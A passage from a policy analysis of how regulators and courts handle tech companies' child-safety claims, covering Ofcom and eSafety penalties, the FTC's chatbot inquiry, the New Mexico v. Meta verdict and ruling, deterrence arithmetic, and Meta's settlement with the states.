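A TikTok spokesperson said the company had inadvertently and significantly undercounted the use of Family Pairing, Bitzionis (2024) reported, so the mistake had made TikTok look worse than it was. The corrected figure was still low. Ofcom's *How are TikTok, Snap and Twitch protecting children from harmful videos?* (2023) now carries a note that 4 to 5 percent of TikTok's British teenage users had the feature switched on in February 2024. Ofcom did not fine TikTok for the low usage.

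Fenix International, which owns OnlyFans, made an error in its own favour. OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, uses software to estimate a new user's age from a selfie. Because the software makes mistakes, anyone who appears younger than a "challenge age" set above 18 must prove in another way that they are over 18. If the software took a 17-year-old for 21, she would face a second check under a challenge age of 23 but would get straight in under a challenge age of 20.

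Fenix told Ofcom that its challenge age was 23, but it had been 20 since November 2021, so Ofcom published inaccurate information that it later had to correct. Fenix learned of the error from its technology supplier on January 4, 2024, more than 16 months after first misinforming Ofcom, and took another 18 days to report it. During those 18 days, it raised the setting to 23 and three days later lowered it to 21. Ofcom (2025) fined the company £1.05 million, after a 30 percent reduction for settling.

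Ofcom learned of both errors from the companies themselves, and Fenix came forward only because a supplier had told it about the setting. The weakness of compulsory questions is that the regulator usually receives a company's own account of something it cannot inspect. Ofcom tries to compensate by being more lenient with companies that confess and harsher with those that delay. This gives a company a reason to report an error it has found, but a weaker reason to look for errors.

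Australia penalized X for leaving questions unanswered, not for giving false answers. In February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, asked Twitter what it was doing about child sexual exploitation material. Twitter merged into X Corp on March 15. X sent a report with gaps two weeks later and supplied the missing information only on May 5, according to the Kyabram Free Press, an Australian newspaper. JURIST's *Australian regulator fines X for failing to cooperate with child sexual abuse* (2023) lists two of the unanswered questions: how long X took to respond to reports of abuse, and what it used to detect the material.

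eSafety demanded A$610,500 that September. X did not pay. It argued in court that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, and lost in October 2024. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* records a second defeat in July 2025. X finally admitted the breach, and in May 2026 the Federal Court ordered it, by consent, to pay A$650,000, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. The judge wanted the penalty to be more than "a cost of doing business". X also had to pay A$100,000 of the regulator's legal costs, according to AP's *Australian judge fines X $465,000 for online safety breach*. The gaps in its report had lasted 37 days and the legal fight about three years.

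### Why a duty to answer works differently

A company may promise the public less to avoid a deception case, but it must still answer a regulator's compulsory questions. The regulator also chooses how those questions are worded. When Ofcom asks for a number, nobody has to argue about whether the answer is puffery or how a reasonable parent would read it.

TikTok's case shows how far deception law differs from the duty to give a regulator accurate information. Ofcom had not published TikTok's wrong figure, so no parent could have relied on it, and a parent who had seen it would have thought less of TikTok's safeguards. A deception case over that figure would have been hopeless. TikTok still had to answer accurately, because Ofcom needed the right number to do its job. Fenix's error could have misled parents, but Ofcom did not have to prove that it had.

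The duty to answer regulators accurately has other limits. Regulators keep many answers confidential, so a company could give the regulator an accurate account and parents a more favorable one. In a country that also bans deception, the difference between the two accounts could become evidence. An accurate answer also doesn't improve the safeguard. If Fenix had told Ofcom the truth in 2022, the challenge age would still have been 20, though Ofcom could have asked why.

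The fine for refusing to answer a regulator can also be small. Ofcom (2026) fined Youngtek Solutions, which runs four pornography sites, £500,000 for having no age checks and £100,000 for not responding to a request for information. Ofcom (2026) later fined another pornography provider £700,000 and £30,000 for the same two failures. Ofcom didn't need either company's answers to establish that the age checks were missing, because anyone who visits a site can see that it has none. A company with a hidden problem might choose to pay £30,000 rather than answer.

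The UK's Online Safety Act allows much larger fines, of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Stephenson Harwood notes that knowingly or recklessly giving Ofcom false information under the Act is a crime, and that senior managers can be liable in some circumstances. Ofcom may soon test its powers over inaccurate answers. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications expanded investigation into Sun Social Media's compliance with duty* reports that in February 2026 Ofcom widened an investigation to examine whether the company had answered it accurately.

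### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

The FTC has a similar power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a study even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) sent such orders to seven companies that offer AI chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It was concerned that children and teenagers might come to trust a chatbot as a friend.

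In the orders, the FTC asked how the companies tested for harm before and after release, what they did to reduce it, and how they enforced their age limits. It also asked what they told users and parents, in advertising and elsewhere, about the chatbots' features and risks. The FTC can therefore compare what each company says in public with what it does, as it did with GeoCities, but without first finding a suspicious claim.

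The public may not see that comparison. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety* reports that the companies had 45 days to respond and that the FTC typically combines or anonymizes such answers before publishing them. A parent reading the final report might learn that some chatbots were poorly tested but not which ones.

By early December 2026 the FTC had published no findings. In June, Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, told MLex (2026) that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", which would be quick, since he said such studies usually take about five years. He expected the answers to help the agency judge whether companies' claims about their chatbots were false, but he did not want to "learn about the market through enforcement". His caution makes sense for a product that regulators barely understand, but it also means that many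 of the chatbots will have changed by the time the report appears, a risk Ferguson raised.

In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. They are part of an investigation of particular companies and could lead more directly to a lawsuit than the agency's earlier demands, one of which went to OpenAI.

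### How long discovery and enforcement took

The table gives dates for seven cases. The Yolo plaintiffs only alleged that the company's statements were false, and X's report was incomplete. Where the first date is uncertain, the table uses the latest month in which the company could have made the statement, so the real delay may be longer.

| Case | First false or incomplete statement | First public exposure | Legal action | Resolution | Statement to exposure | Exposure to resolution |
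|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toysmart: promise never to share data | May 2000, when the promise began to fail | By July 2000 | July 2000 | July 2000 | Up to 2 months | Under 2 months |
| VTech: encryption | By November 2015 | November 2015 | January 2018 | January 2018 | Unknown | 26 months |
| Yolo: threats to ban and unmask bullies | By June 2020 | May 2021 | May 2021 | May 2026, plaintiffs lost | At least 11 months | 60 months |
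| NGL: fake messages | About June 2022 | By August 2022 | July 2024 | July 2024 | About 2 months | 23 months |
| OnlyFans: challenge age | By September 2022 | May 2024 | May 2024 | March 2025 | At least 20 months | 10 months |
| X: unanswered questions | March 2023 | October 2023 | September 2023 | May 2026 | 7 months | 31 months |
| TikTok: parental controls data | September 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 | July 2024 | 3 months | 7 months |

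The table includes only cases that somebody discovered and pursued, so it probably makes discovery look faster than it usually is. False claims that nobody has noticed would have the longest delays.

In the VTech and NGL cases, the problem was public for about two years before the FTC acted. A thirteen-year-old who downloaded NGL in the summer of 2022 was about fifteen when the company settled and sixteen when the FTC announced a refund process in January 2026. The British cases moved faster once public, partly because TikTok and Fenix had already admitted their errors to the regulator. But OnlyFans' wrong setting stayed hidden longer than any other problem with a known start date, because nobody outside the company and its supplier could see it.

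The two slowest cases went furthest in court. Judges spent much of their time in the X case on whether the company had to answer at all, and in the Yolo case on whether the company's statements were the kind a court could enforce.

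## Proving deception in court: New Mexico v. Meta

NGL settled on the day the FTC sued it, so nobody had to prove in court that its filter had failed. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, went to trial in Santa Fe. In March 2026, after nearly seven weeks, the jury found against it. This was the first state child safety case against a social media company to reach a jury verdict.

Unlike the FTC, New Mexico had to prove that Meta knowingly made false or misleading statements. The model jury instructions in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-25 Appendix NMRA* (2022) set out three elements of a deceptive practice under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The company must have made a false or misleading statement, it must have done so knowingly, and the statement must be of a type that tends to deceive people. The knowledge requirement made Meta's internal records much more important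 than they would be in an FTC case. Under the third element, the state, like the FTC, did not have to prove that anyone had relied on a statement.

### The test accounts

In 2023, investigators working for Attorney General Raúl Torrez set up decoy accounts of children aged 14 and under, according to the Rio Rancho Observer's *'Not safe spaces for children'*. Issa Bee, an invented 13-year-old girl on Facebook, quickly attracted more than 6,700 followers, most of them men aged 18 to 40, the Albuquerque Journal reported. Men sent her sexually explicit photos, and one offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby". Another decoy posed as a mother offering her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking. Meta failed to disable that account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026).

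The investigators recorded what reached the fictional children and how Meta responded. The response matters more in a deception case, because a company can honestly say that it works hard to stop predators and still miss some. But a handful of accounts cannot show how often a safeguard fails, and neither can the reporters' tests of NGL's filter.

### What Meta said and what its staff had found

AP reported that jurors considered specific safety statements by Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and global head of safety Antigone Davis. They also considered what Meta had left out. The state argued that the company's public assurances conflicted with research it had mostly kept secret, according to *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026). The table lists the main subjects of dispute and the state's evidence on each. Most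 of the internal documents appear in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, 2026). The judge wrote those findings after a second trial, so the jurors may not have seen every document.

| What Meta said or left out | What the state used against it |
|---|---|
| It presented its platforms as safe for children | Warnings from employees and outside experts; the test accounts; a 2023 presentation in which staff wrote that "Teens have worse integrity experiences than adults" |
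| It did not fully disclose the risk of child exploitation, including through its recommendations | Internal tests from 2019, in which teenagers were 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "Groomers"; a 2020 chat in which an employee blamed one feature, People You May Know, for 80 percent of "violating adult/minor connections" |
| It did not fully disclose the risk of compulsive use | A 2018 report that described features such as autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like"; a 2022 presentation, according to which 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use |
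| It banned children under 13 | The state's argument that Meta had no effective age checks |

The 2019 tests are probably the most damaging evidence. They supplied the rate that the investigators could not, and they concerned something Meta's own software did, so the company could not blame it entirely on its users. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later advised Instagram's well-being team, told the jury that Instagram is built to match people with whatever they like, so for a man who seeks out children "it will be really good at connecting you with little girls".

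The evidence on the under-13 ban looks weaker. The judge in the TikTok case pointed out, about dangerous challenges, that a company can have a rule without being able to enforce it. Even the New Mexico judge, who was otherwise hard on Meta, accepted that it is far more difficult to determine the age of users near 13, because they usually have no identity card or purchase history.

### Meta's defense

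Meta argued to the jury that it had never guaranteed absolute safety for teenagers, and that it had disclosed the risks and admitted that some bad material got through. On this view, a company that says it removes most of this material has not lied when a child sees the rest. Kevin Huff, one of Meta's lawyers, said in his opening statement that the company removed the "vast, vast majority" of such content, the Albuquerque Journal reported. In closing, he argued that the state had to prove that Meta had intentionally lied, and that no witness or document had proved this.

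Meta also accused the state of cherry-picking documents. This objection has some merit, because internal files, like leaks, count most against companies that study the harm they may cause.

Meta's best evidence was that its public Community Standards Enforcement Reports estimate the "prevalence" of content that breaks its rules. In August the judge found these reports insufficient, partly because they were hard to find. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section that held them. In the app, a user had to open a menu, then the help pages, then the community guidelines. New users saw no link to the reports when they signed up.

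The judge also relied on an expert, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the figures reflected Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems were. This criticism is more serious than the one about links. A prevalence figure can be accurate for what it measures and still mislead a parent who takes it as the chance that a child will meet a predator or see a video about suicide. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing safety test results without explaining what the tests would miss.

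### How the jury counted to 75,000

New Mexico can collect up to $5,000 per violation, so the size of the penalty depended on what counted as a violation. The judge told jurors to count people rather than statements. They had to decide how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been.

The state sought penalties for every teenage user. Its lawyer, Linda Singer, multiplied 208,700 monthly users by $5,000, then doubled the result because the state had brought two claims under the Act, for a total of about $2.1 billion. According to Quartz, the state said the number of users came from Meta. Singer also offered a lower figure of $1.3 billion, based on an estimate that 21 percent of teenage users had experienced harm. One violation per harmed user on each claim would give only about $438 million,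 so she was presumably counting several per user. Huff complained that he had learned of the request only that weekend and that no expert had explained the numbers.

After a day of deliberation, the jury found 37,500 violations for each of the two claims and chose the maximum penalty for every violation, for a total of 75,000 violations and $375 million. Juror Linda Payton told AP that the panel had compromised on the number of teenagers affected but thought each child was worth the full amount. If the jurors reasoned that way, they may have answered a slightly different question from the judge's, because a teenager whom Instagram harmed might have joined even with a warning. It is hard to see how the jury could have measured how many would have.

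Dinzeo and colleagues and KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) both reported an even split of the penalty between the two claims. Half, $187.5 million, was for deceptive practices, and half was for "unconscionable" practices, meaning that Meta had unfairly taken advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. A company can do that without saying anything false. The two halves are not entirely separate, because the judge's instruction tied the number of violations under either claim to what young people had been told. Still, $187.5 million is a more accurate figure than $375 million for the penalty for false safety statements.

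A later New Mexico case against Meta, which concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook rather than child safety, shows how much a penalty depends on how violations are counted. The jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. At one violation per lie, the maximum penalty would have been $130,000. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reported that the jury instead found 43,899,720 violations, which at $5,000 each came to about $219 billion, and that the judge reduced this to $25 billion in October 2026. The reduced penalty is still 67 times the child safety penalty. It may be reduced again, since Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, found that Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction on appeal.

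### The public nuisance ruling

The second phase began in May 2026 without a jury. Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which New Mexico law defines as an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Earlier nuisance cases in the state involved polluted water and a smoky junkyard. Meta's lawyers hoped to limit what the judge could order, so they compared the company to a factory, which they said he could order to stop polluting but could not close. He accepted the comparison but ruled against Meta, treating Facebook and Instagram as the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

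Much of the evidence in this phase came from the state's schools, clinics and police. Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, used a state survey to estimate that 21 percent of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that research had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm, but the judge found their approach too restrictive. Ward's estimate covers all social media, however, and New Mexico's teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms. To connect the harm to Meta, the judge relied partly on educators who said Instagram caused them the most trouble.

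On August 6 the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame.

This money does not depend on anything Meta said. The judge treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta had behaved unreasonably, but he held that the other evidence was enough without them. So only about a fifth of the $942 million that New Mexico has won in this case comes from the deception claim.

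The judge also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must limit these users to a combined 90 hours a month, stop most notifications to them overnight and during school hours, and prevent adults they are not connected to from messaging them. It must also show these users a banner with links to safety information at least once a week. The judge considered such disclosures fundamental because they addressed the conduct behind the jury's verdict, and because the First Amendment and Section 230 limited his ability to address harmful content directly.

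The order also covers AI chatbots. The judge wrote that Meta had spent much of both phases explaining how teenagers got around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized conversations between its chatbots and users under 18, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor. A company can prohibit something in its terms of use, but preventing these conversations requires the chatbot to refuse every time, even when a teenager keeps trying. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports Torrez as saying that Meta's settlement with other states that month contained no such ban.

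The judge granted only part of what New Mexico requested. He refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, although the 2019 tests had shown their effects. He also refused to appoint an independent monitor because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure. Meta must instead report on its own compliance twice a year.

Mike Masnick, who says he does not trust Zuckerberg either, criticized the ruling in Techdirt, arguing that judges have no expertise in designing apps. His worry is reasonable for a limit as specific as 90 hours, but he acknowledged that Meta had suggested many of the changes itself and had already made some of them.

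### The threat to leave and the appeal

In April 2026, between the two phases, Meta said in a court filing that it would have to withdraw its services from New Mexico if the judge ordered it to verify users' ages. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) quoted Torrez's reply that the dispute was "not about technological capability". Meta also complained that the state made no such demands of other popular platforms, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*.

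The judge largely sided with Meta on age checks. He thought that imposing strict checks on one company would just send teenagers to its competitors. He also concluded that COPPA, a law meant to protect children's privacy, prevented him from ordering Meta to ask young children for personal data, even to find out their age. This made it harder to keep them off a platform that bans them. He adopted Meta's own proposals, which include better age-estimation software, but called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

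Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the August ruling. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez expected the appeals to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. The five-year period for the new court-ordered safeguards stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment. Education Week (2026) noted that Meta had no deadline for introducing the safeguards. Children in New Mexico may therefore wait a long time for them.

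### Whether public evidence would have been enough

The verdict came 27 months after the complaint. Meta moved the case to federal court, which sent it back in February 2024. Meta then asked the state court to dismiss it. According to Tech Policy Press, the judge refused in May 2024 and let the case proceed through discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. The trial started almost two years later.

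Without those documents, New Mexico would probably have lost on deception. Its test accounts showed men approaching a fictitious girl, but Meta already admitted that some predators got through. To show that Meta's assurances were misleading, the state needed evidence that the danger was greater than a parent would have guessed from them. Only Meta could calculate what share of the people it recommended to groomers were teenagers. The state also had to prove knowledge, which is very difficult to do from outside the company.

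Frances Haugen's leak had made some of Meta's research public before the lawsuit, but a state cannot count on a leak. A state that sues without internal documents needs enough outside evidence to get past a motion to dismiss. The test accounts helped provide that evidence, though they could not have been enough to win the case by themselves.

The FTC might need less evidence than New Mexico did, since it does not have to prove that a company knew its claims were false. A few failed tests could be enough to show that a claim as specific as NGL's is deceptive. But if a company promises only to work hard on safety, the FTC would face much the same problem as New Mexico, because an outsider can't easily tell a safeguard that sometimes fails from one that hardly works.

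## Do the penalties outweigh the gains?

The Santa Fe jury's $375 million penalty came to about two days' profit for Meta, but that doesn't show it was too small to deter false safety claims. A company deciding whether to make such a claim would compare the penalty with what the claim earns, not with its total profit, and would also consider how likely it is to be caught.

### The deterrence condition

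A penalty deters a company that acts purely on financial grounds only if

chance of paying × penalty > gain

The idea is usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. The gain is the extra money the company makes by lying instead of telling the truth.

The messaging app's owner told parents that a filter blocked bullying when there was no filter. If that claim were worth $20 million a year, partly from parents who would otherwise have said no and partly from moderators the owner did not have to hire, the gain after five years would be $100 million. If the owner had a 30 percent chance of having to pay, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million ÷ 0.3, or about $333 million, to outweigh that gain. A penalty of $150 million would look severe, but its expected cost would be only $45 million, so the owner could still expect to profit from the lie.

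The 30 percent has to cover both discovery and a successful lawsuit. If someone has a 60 percent chance of noticing the missing filter, and a regulator who hears of it has a 50 percent chance of suing and winning, the combined chance is 30 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, because nobody can count the false claims that stay hidden. For small apps it is probably much lower. Reyes and colleagues found more than 3,300 children's apps that potentially violated COPPA, and few of their developers faced a lawsuit. If the chance were 1 percent, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $10 billion, which no small developer could pay.

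Delay raises the required penalty in two ways. If the case takes two more years and the owner keeps making the claim, the gain grows to $140 million and the penalty must exceed $467 million. Even if the owner stops after five years, he can invest the money until he has to pay. At a 10 percent annual return, $20 million received at the end of each year would grow to about $163 million three years after the final $20 million arrived, and the penalty would have to exceed $542 million.

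Not every company calculates like this. Some false claims are accidents, and an executive who approves one may leave before the company is penalized. But the condition is a useful test of whether the law at least makes honesty cheaper than deception.

### Legal limits on the money

Penalties often do not outweigh the gains from a first false statement, because the FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for one. The exception is when a company knowingly does something the Commission has already found deceptive in a contested case against someone else. Settlements do not count for that purpose, and nearly all the children's cases have ended in settlements.

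Refunds are also harder to get than they used to be. For decades the FTC used section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions injunctions but not money, to ask federal courts to make companies give up what they had earned by deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans, a lower court had ordered $1.27 billion in repayments. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) did not authorize such orders.

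The FTC can still go to court for refunds when a company has broken certain rules or statutes. For a false statement alone, it must first win an order through its own slower process, then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company can also agree to refunds, as Epic Games did in 2022 when it agreed to pay $245 million over tricking players into purchases.

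Even an unrestricted power to order refunds would compensate customers without meeting the deterrence condition, unless the company was sure to get caught. If the most the app's owner can lose is the $100 million he made, a 30 percent chance of having to refund it costs him $30 million on average, and he comes out $70 million ahead.

Per-violation penalties can exceed the gain. In 2025, COPPA allowed up to $53,088 per violation. New Mexico allows $5,000, and the two California laws used against Meta allow $2,500 each. Multiplied by millions of users, these amounts become unrealistically large. Meta calculated that losing to the states at trial could cost as much as $1.4 trillion, close to its market value, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026).

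No company should expect to pay the theoretical maximum. Courts must consider a company's ability to pay, among other factors, when they set a federal civil penalty, and regulators usually settle for far less. Disney's $10 million penalty would cover only 188 COPPA violations at the 2025 maximum, and many more children than that must have watched its videos.

### What companies have paid

The table lists eleven cases. The revenue figures are from the companies' annual reports, except Meta's, which Newsday (2026) gives as $201 billion for 2025. Epic's penalty figure excludes the separate $245 million for refunds.

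| Case | Year | Amount | Company's annual revenue | Amount as share of revenue | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities | 1998 | None | Not compared | None | False statements |
| VTech | 2018 | $650,000 | About $2.1 billion | 0.03% | Both |
| Musical.ly | 2019 | $5.7 million | Private company | Unknown | Duty |
| YouTube (Alphabet) | 2019 | $170 million | $162 billion | 0.1% | Duty |
| Epic Games, children's privacy | 2022 | $275 million | Private company | Unknown | Duty |
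| NGL | 2024 | $5 million | Private company | Unknown | Both |
| Cognosphere | 2025 | $20 million | Private company | Unknown | Both |
| Disney | 2025 | $10 million | $94 billion | 0.01% | Duty |
| TikTok | 2026 | $400 million | Private company | Unknown | Duty |
| Meta, New Mexico jury | 2026 | $375 million | $201 billion | 0.2% | Both |
| Meta, main state settlement | 2026 | $12.19 billion guaranteed | $201 billion | 6%, spread over ten years | Both |

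Federal penalties have grown quickly. Musical.ly's $5.7 million civil penalty was the largest the FTC had ever obtained in a children's privacy case, according to JURIST's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children’s privacy*. Seven years later TikTok, the company that Musical.ly became, agreed to pay $400 million, about 70 times as much. It owes $300 million immediately and $100 million once a court lifts the earlier order against Musical.ly.

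But the three largest federal penalties in the table, against TikTok, Epic and YouTube, were all for breaches of duties, so the TikTok settlement doesn't show that broken safety promises are expensive. GeoCities, the only company in the table whose case rested on false statements alone, paid nothing. The largest amount clearly imposed for false statements about child safety is the $187.5 million half of the New Mexico verdict, which the state won under its own law.

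We cannot tell whether a penalty was large enough from its share of revenue alone. Disney paid less than an hour's revenue, but it may also have gained little from the data at issue. YouTube's $170 million penalty was 0.1 percent of Alphabet's revenue but about 1 percent of the $15 billion that YouTube earned from advertising that year. To apply the deterrence condition, we would need to know how much of that $15 billion depended on children's data. VTech paid about 22 cents for each child with an account, which seems very little, but proper encryption might not have cost it much more.

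State law can produce far larger penalties for false statements, as the $25 billion judgment over Facebook's privacy claims shows. The judgment also reduces the benefit of delay. Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that Meta owes 15 percent annual interest until it pays. That is $3.75 billion a year on the full amount, so a failed appeal would be very expensive. The interest does not make up for the eight years between the scandal's exposure and the judgment.

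### Meta's payments to the states

Meta settled with almost every state in August 2026, during the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Texas made a separate deal, New Mexico already had its verdict, and Florida refused to join.

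Meta may pay less than the $18 billion reported in headlines. The main agreement guarantees $12.19 billion over ten years and rises to about $17.1 billion only if rival platforms accept similar terms. The Texas settlement accounts for the rest. JURIST reported it as more than $1 billion, while Insurance Journal wrote "up to" $1 billion.

Officials did not even agree on the guaranteed amount. In *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*, Gioino (2026) reports that the District of Columbia put it at $12.1 billion, Connecticut at $12.19 billion and Meta at $12.7 billion. Meta's figure probably includes the Texas money. If so, roughly half of that money may be conditional too, which would explain the "up to".

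Meta says it will release the remaining $5.3 billion or so only if TikTok and YouTube adopt a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, a nighttime block and age checks, and together pay the same amount as Meta. Connecticut's attorney general also named Snapchat. The Daily Journal reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, questioned whether this was likely, since the other companies were not part of the lawsuit. Lawyers replied that several states had cases pending against those companies or were considering laws with similar requirements. She approved the agreement the same day.

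The conditional money does little to deter Meta, because it depends on what Meta's competitors do. The states' 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry worked the opposite way, as Gioino points out. It reduced a company's payments if the company lost market share to firms that had not signed. Meta pays more if its competitors accept the same restrictions, which would also end its disadvantage to them.

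The guaranteed $12.19 billion is $1.22 billion a year over ten years, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue and about 2 percent of its 2025 profit, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly $60 billion. Spreading the payments out also lowers the settlement's effective cost. If Meta paid $12.7 billion, its own figure for the guaranteed amount, in ten equal annual installments and could earn 5 percent a year on the money in the meantime, the payments would be worth about $9.8 billion today.

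That is close to the $9.89 billion charge that Meta recorded for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026, although the company may have calculated it differently. The charge equaled 43 percent of what Meta's operating profit for the quarter would have been without it, based on figures from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). So the settlement can look trivial or painful, depending on whether one compares it with Meta's finances over ten years or over three months.

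Nobody can say how much of the money is for false statements, because the agreement settles all of the states' claims together. The states accused Meta of misleading the public, designing its apps to encourage compulsive use, and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Another $459 million or so was for the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, which was not about child safety.

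Still, the deterrence condition gives a rough idea of whether the payment was large enough. If Meta had known in advance that it faced a 30 percent chance of having to pay $12.19 billion, its expected cost would have been about $3.7 billion. The practices the states complained of would have been worth that risk if, over five years, they brought in more than about $730 million a year, or 0.4 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta denies wrongdoing, and nobody has published an estimate of what those practices earned. But 0.4 percent is a small share of revenue for features that the states say were meant to keep teenagers scrolling.

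### A cost of doing business?

Many critics think Meta is paying too little. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, called the payments "peanuts". Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, told Gioino that New Mexico had won about $445 per resident, roughly ten times what the national settlement would pay. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since Meta is appealing in New Mexico, while the other states have a signed agreement. The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), a privacy group, argued that Meta still earns its money by selling young people's attention and that the penalty "does not change that calculation".

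Critics also point out that Meta's shares closed up about 1 percent on the day of the settlement. With a market value of about $1.46 trillion, that is a gain of nearly $15 billion, more than the company had just guaranteed to pay. But the settlement also removed a small chance of a catastrophic verdict, so the rise does not show that investors thought the payment trivial.

Supporters of the settlement reply that the payment is only part of what a company loses. Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) calls the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". The statement also credits damaging evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. Jurors had already heard from Instagram's head and from current and former employees, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta presumably made part of its payment to prevent further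 testimony. This suggests that companies fear disclosure, but it also means that the public learned less than it would have from a full trial.

Disclosure can be expensive because other plaintiffs can use the information in their own lawsuits. Individuals and families have brought more than 3,000 injury claims against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, and school districts have filed about 1,300 more lawsuits. The settlement does not end any of these. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to one young woman. If 3,000 claims each won that much, the total would be $18 billion, though many claims will fail or settle for less. Most of these plaintiffs allege bad design rather than deception, so an AI developer that made a false safety claim but had no identifiable victims would have less to fear from such lawsuits.

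The required changes to Facebook and Instagram may cost Meta more than the payments. Teenagers face a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Less time on the apps means fewer ads, which bring in nearly all of Meta's revenue. A 0.6 percent drop in revenue would cost Meta as much each year as the guaranteed payments do. Meta hasn't said how much of its advertising revenue comes from teenagers, so the actual cost could be well below that.

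Legal bills, embarrassment and new restrictions make getting caught worse, but they do little to make it more likely. A higher chance of detection would allow a much smaller penalty to deter false claims. If the app's owner faced a 60 percent chance of paying instead of 30 percent, the penalty needed to deter him would fall from $333 million to $167 million. The settlement gives Meta an independent auditor with access to its data and staff, and bans the company from making further false statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If the auditor does the job well, any further false claim by Meta should be harder to hide.

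## What consent orders require and who checks

Meta's independent auditor can inspect the company's raw data and internal messages. But under the settlement, the audit does not cover whether Meta tells parents the truth about its safety features, even though the states sued partly over false statements. This omission is easy to overlook because a consent order (a binding settlement that a court or agency enters) usually contains several kinds of terms, some much easier to check than others.

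### What outsiders can check

The table sorts the conduct terms by what somebody outside the company could find out.

| Term | Example | What someone can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on false statements | NGL may not misrepresent what its AI can do | The wording of a claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Required safeguard | GeoCities had to get parents' consent before collecting young children's data | Whether the safeguard exists | How often it fails |
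| Deletion of data or AI models | Meta must delete most of the data it collects to check ages | The company's deletion records | Copies, and models trained on the data |
| Ban on serving minors | NGL must turn away anyone who gives an age under 18 | Whether the app refuses a user who admits to being 15 | How many children lie |
| Company report | Meta must report on its own compliance in New Mexico twice a year | Whether the report answers the questions | What the company got wrong or left out |
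| Outside audit | An auditor will examine Meta for five years | Whatever the order lets the auditor see | Whatever the order excludes |

A ban on false statements does little by itself to protect children. It raises the penalty for another false claim, but someone still has to catch that claim, and the company can comply by deleting the original one without improving the safeguard.

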